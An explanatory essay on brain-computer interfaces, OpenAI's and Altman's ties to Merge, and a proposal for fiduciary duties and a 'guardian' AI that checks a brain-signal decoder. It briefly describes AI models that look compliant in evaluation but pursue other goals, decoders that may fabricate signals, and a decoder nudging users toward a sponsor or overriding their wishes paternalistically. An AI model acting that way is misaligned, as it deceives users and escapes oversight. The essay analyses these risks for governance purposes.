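Sam Altman runs OpenAI and co-founded Merge "in a personal capacity". The Financial Times reported in 2025 that he would not invest in Merge, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). Founders can own shares without investing, so he could still profit if Merge succeeds.

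Altman's outside interests were already under scrutiny. In May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for its conflict-of-interest policies and its audit committee's records. The letter concerns other companies, chiefly the fusion firm Helion, and doesn't mention Merge. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been "forthright" about his ties to other companies. None of this shows that anyone acted improperly over Merge.

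The committee wants to know whether OpenAI is using its money properly. A future user would worry instead about whether the software that interprets her intent would favour its investor's products. Altman has said he would like to "think something and have ChatGPT respond to it", according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*. Suppose a woman wonders when the chemist closes. Her decoder could treat that as a passing thought, a web search, a message to her carer or a question for ChatGPT. If OpenAI earned money from ChatGPT questions, it would have a reason to want the decoder to choose ChatGPT.

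### What a fiduciary owes

The law has special rules for fiduciaries, people who hold power over someone who can't easily check on them. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance is a fiduciary, and a doctor is one in many respects. A fiduciary has a duty of loyalty, so the trustee can't sell the child's house to himself at a bargain price. He also has a duty of care, which requires him to manage the money competently. And he must disclose conflicts of interest, just as a doctor who partly owns a scanning clinic should tell patients so before referring them there. An ordinary shop owes its customers much less, and can recommend the phone with the biggest profit margin as long as it doesn't deceive anyone.

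In *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*, Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose applying these duties, along with confidentiality, to BCIs built on brain foundation models. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Users can't see how a BCI interprets their signals, and it may act too fast for them to intervene.
2. It may use signals that the user is not aware of producing.
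3. Its AI may learn to pursue something other than the user's interests.
4. Consent and privacy law do not prevent this.
5. The law already imposes fiduciary duties where one party has this kind of power over another.
6. BCI companies should therefore owe such duties, and engineers should build them into the software.

Users can check some of the software's work, so the claim that they can't is too broad. T15 reads his sentences before he lets the computer speak them, and T5 could see his cursor going the wrong way. But neither man can see what caused an error. A wrong sentence looks the same whether it comes from a noisy electrode, a heavy language model prior or a marketing deal. Speed is also partly a design choice, because a cursor has to respond within a fraction of a second but a payment can wait for confirmation.

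The concern about unconscious signals is better supported. In Li and colleagues' simulation, neural activity from before the cue to move was usually enough to send a robotic arm towards the right object. Bhattacharjee and colleagues imagine a similar arm for a person with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs). Their system is allowed to use preparatory brain activity to make the arm more responsive, but not to start a movement based on that activity alone.

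That rule is hard to apply when a user changes his mind. Suppose the arm normally moves when the decoder estimates a 90% chance that its user is trying to reach, and preparatory activity lowers the threshold to 70%. A man prepares to reach for another glass of wine, then decides against it. If the leftover activity brings the estimate to 75%, the arm moves. The software has followed the rule but acted on an intention he had dropped. A safer version would restore the higher threshold when the preparatory activity faded.

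Evidence that a BCI might optimize for the wrong goal comes mostly from other kinds of AI, which sometimes meet their stated objective in ways nobody wanted. No one has shown a BCI learning to manipulate its user. But a decoder can serve its user badly without manipulating them. Kim and colleagues showed that equally accurate decoders can lead to very different amounts of wasted movement.

The paper is largely right about privacy law, at least in the United States, where the state laws would do little about an update that changed a user's sentences without collecting new data. Its comparison with doctors is weaker, because a doctor can put her patient first without breaking a promise to anyone else, while a company's directors also have obligations to its shareholders.

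Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that BCI firms could become public benefit corporations, which may weigh a public purpose against profit. Weighing users' interests against profit is a looser obligation than loyalty to them. OpenAI has this corporate form, yet ten state attorneys general asked the US securities regulator to examine its filings over Altman's reported entanglements, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

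### Whether software can owe a duty

Software can't owe a legal duty, because nobody can sue it or take away its licence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sometimes describe the BCI itself as the fiduciary, but their draft legislation sensibly puts the duties on the business. A company that handles neural data would become a "Fiduciary Data Controller". It could not use the data against the consumer's best interests, and would have to test and monitor any AI that interpreted the data. The AI's substantial decisions would need an explanation that let regulators, auditors or consumers judge whose interests it had served.

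A duty of loyalty would give a user stronger grounds for a legal claim than existing state law does. If a decoder update shortened her sentences, she could argue that the company was using her brain signals against her interests. The company would answer that faster speech is in her interests, so the outcome would depend on who defines her interests.

The clause also contains no remedy, such as a right to sue or to return to the earlier decoder, so legislators would have to add one. If they put the clause into California's privacy law, which the paper treats as a possible foundation, a small implant company could be exempt because it falls below that law's size thresholds. And the duty would do little for users if the company went bankrupt, as the maker of Rita Leggett's implant did.

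### A model that checks another model

The technical half of the proposal uses two models. The base model decodes brain signals and proposes actions. A separate "guardian" model checks each action or data transfer against written rules and blocks or redirects any that break them. For example, the guardian should block an advertiser's request for a user's recordings.

Experts such as ethicists, medical practitioners and legal professionals would train the guardian by rating its decisions in simulated situations. The guardian could also learn from examples of how doctors and lawyers handle confidential information. Testers would then try to trick it, and a restricted computing environment would limit what either model could reach if something went wrong. The paper does not include people with implants among its examples of experts, although elsewhere it supports letting users shape and overrule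 the AI's decisions.

A guardian would be much better at checking where data goes than whether a decoded sentence matches what the user meant. The destination of a recording is a plain fact, and engineers may be able to prove mathematically that certain data can't leave the device. To know whether "call a doctor" should have been "call my doctor", the guardian would have to decode the brain signals itself. If it was trained on the same recordings as the base model, it would probably make many of the same mistakes.

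False alarms could also make a guardian tiresome to use. T15 produces roughly 480 sentences in a ten-hour day. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 seriously misrepresents him, and a guardian catches 90% of those but wrongly stops 1% of the rest. It would catch a bad sentence about every other day and stop nearly five good ones a day, so about 11 of every 12 interruptions would be mistakes. Restricting the guardian to payments, data sharing and other consequential actions would avoid most of these false alarms.

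Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that developers set the limits of such safeguards and may change them under financial pressure. A company that can update both models can loosen the guardian when it changes the decoder. The guardian would still help against intruders and honest mistakes, but would offer little protection from the company. An outside body could hold the power to approve changes to the guardian, much as an escrow body might hold signing keys. The device should keep running the last approved version during the review, because silencing the user would be worse.

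The paper accepts that a guardian is not enough and adds four further layers of governance:

- Independent bodies, such as neuroethics committees, would review how the system behaves.
- Law would make the fiduciary duties binding.
- Companies would change their own structure, for example by having a committee review products before release or placing neural data in a separate trust.
- Countries would coordinate their standards, so that companies could not simply move to the place with the weakest rules.

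These layers would put some checks outside the developer's control, but some would suit today's implants better than others. A data trust could control the recordings a company uses to train a general model, but a person's own decoder needs her signals all day and can't wait for a trustee's permission.

### Alignment when the instruction is a guess

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the design of a loyal BCI "fundamentally an AI alignment problem". Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what people intend. Its familiar difficulties include poorly chosen proxies, models that behave well in training but badly in new situations, and models that learn to look compliant during evaluation but pursue something else in use.

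When someone types a request to a chatbot, an evaluator can compare the request with the response. With a BCI, the AI also writes the request. If the decoder turns "call my doctor" into "call a doctor", an assistant that places the call has followed its instructions, and the error won't appear in the log. An evaluator therefore needs other evidence of what the user intended, such as sentences she was asked to say or corrections she made with her eyes.

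This becomes more important as an implant ages. The paper expects foundation models to fill in signals lost as sensors degrade, and warns that they could start fabricating signals instead of recovering them. When most of Noland Arbaugh's implant's threads moved, his cursor control got noticeably worse. A model that filled in the missing signals well enough might have kept the cursor moving smoothly while less and less of the movement came from him.

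A user would struggle to detect this kind of bias alone. Suppose two taxi firms have names that are equally easy to decode, but after a marketing deal the decoder gets the sponsor's name right 93% of the time and its rival's 87%. If she asks for each firm 20 times, chance alone could easily produce a gap of ten percentage points, so she couldn't tell that the decoder was biased. An auditor with 1,000 recorded attempts at each name could detect the six-point gap, because chance would rarely produce one larger than three points. The auditor would need recordings from many users and access to the decoder, and the company controls that access.

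### When a user's own wishes conflict

A decoder can be loyal to its user's interests only if someone knows what those interests are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recognise that "best interest" is hard to define and measure. Sometimes the user's wishes conflict with each other.

Suppose a woman with a speech implant has a difficult relationship with her brother. She has told her AI assistant that she wants to repair the relationship, and has set a rule that messages to him after 10 p.m. wait until morning. At 11 p.m. he writes that at eight the next morning he will sign the papers to sell their late mother's house. The decoder picks up her first reaction, "You've always been selfish." She also wants to stop the sale.

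| What the system obeys | What it does | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her quick reaction | Sends the insult at once | She might have thought better of it a second later |
| Her stated instruction | Holds every message until morning | He may sign before she can object |
| Her long-term goal | Sends a gentle request to talk | He doesn't learn how angry she is, and the words are not hers |

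Her quick reaction is the worst guide, because having a thought is different from deciding to express it. Her long-term goal gives the software the most freedom, though it sounds like the wisest guide. The software has to infer what will help the relationship, and she may think an honest quarrel would do more good than another polite exchange. The paper also suggests that, in some cultures, handling neural data in a person's best interest could include considering their family and community. If a developer applied that idea to speech, her decoder might favor her brother's interests over hers.

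The user's instruction is the best default, but she needs to be able to override it. The software could show her the draft, remind her of the rule and let her send, edit or discard the message with an eye-operated button. This resembles what the paper calls soft paternalism, in which the AI warns the user instead of blocking her.

An easy override could defeat the purpose of the rule, which she made because she doesn't trust herself late at night. When she sets the rule, she could add a delay of perhaps ten minutes before any override takes effect, which would still leave time to stop the sale. The delay should never apply to a call for help, and she should be the one to choose its length.

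The paper's other suggestion, dynamic consent, is riskier for speech. The AI would pause if it detected that the user was confused or under pressure, ask questions, and continue once the user showed "genuine understanding". That may be reasonable before a user shares years of brain recordings with a company. But people who speak through a decoder should be able to say something rash without first proving that they understand it, as other people can.

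Loyalty in a speech decoder should mean fidelity to what the user is trying to say, which makes a court interpreter a better model than a trustee. A trustee may overrule a beneficiary for her own good, but an interpreter who softened a witness's testimony to help her would be failing at the job. A broader duty to protect the user's interests makes more sense for the use of her data and for stimulation that may affect her judgement.

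### Simpler measures

Several simpler measures would protect users without anyone having to define their best interests. Parts of them already exist.

| Measure | What exists | Still a proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running the decoder locally | T15's language models run on computers in his home | A legal requirement to do so |
| Settings held by the user | T15's cursor settings and privacy mode; the pause button for Medtronic's stimulator | User control over the weight of the language model |
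| Independent audit | FDA review of safety and effectiveness | Regular audits of whose interests a decoder serves |
| Separating the decoder from a commercial assistant | Bradford Smith's implant and Grok had separate functions | A rule that keeps them separate |
| Guardian model | General methods for training AI on written principles | A guardian for a BCI |

Local processing is the best established of these proposals. If the decoder runs at home, the company can't alter a sentence on its server or cut the user off by shutting that server down. The company can still change the decoder's objective in the next update.

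Letting users control the settings would deal with part of that problem. A user could choose how much weight the decoder gives its language model, or turn off any preference for particular services, and the decoder would keep her choices after an update. Most people would probably leave the defaults alone, as clinicians often did with Medtronic's stimulator, so audits would still be necessary.

Separating the decoder from the assistant matters most for a company with OpenAI's position in Merge. The decoder would show its text to the user first, and an assistant would receive only what she chose to send. She could pick an assistant from any company, and the decoder's maker would earn nothing extra when she used one. This would make the system somewhat slower and perhaps less accurate, since an assistant that knows what she is working on could help the decoder guess her meaning.

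Some developers instead want decoders to send instructions automatically. *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) describes the plans of Conduit, a company that trains models to turn brain signals recorded without surgery into text. On an imagined morning in 2027, a headband picks up a user's vague thoughts, and a model turns them into instructions and sends them to an OpenAI agent every ten seconds. During a coffee break, a passing thought about the next day's lunch sets the agent to work on another task. The user has switched on automatic sending and is delighted with it.

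In the version for 2030, AI companies train their models to work directly with Conduit's internal representation of a person's thoughts. Bashkansky considers these scenes optimistic but highly plausible, and none of them describes an existing product. If the 2030 version came true, the decoder might no longer send the assistant a sentence that the user could read or that an auditor could compare with what she meant. A developer could preserve that check by having the decoder produce a readable version of each instruction and wait for her approval before the assistant did anything she couldn't undo.
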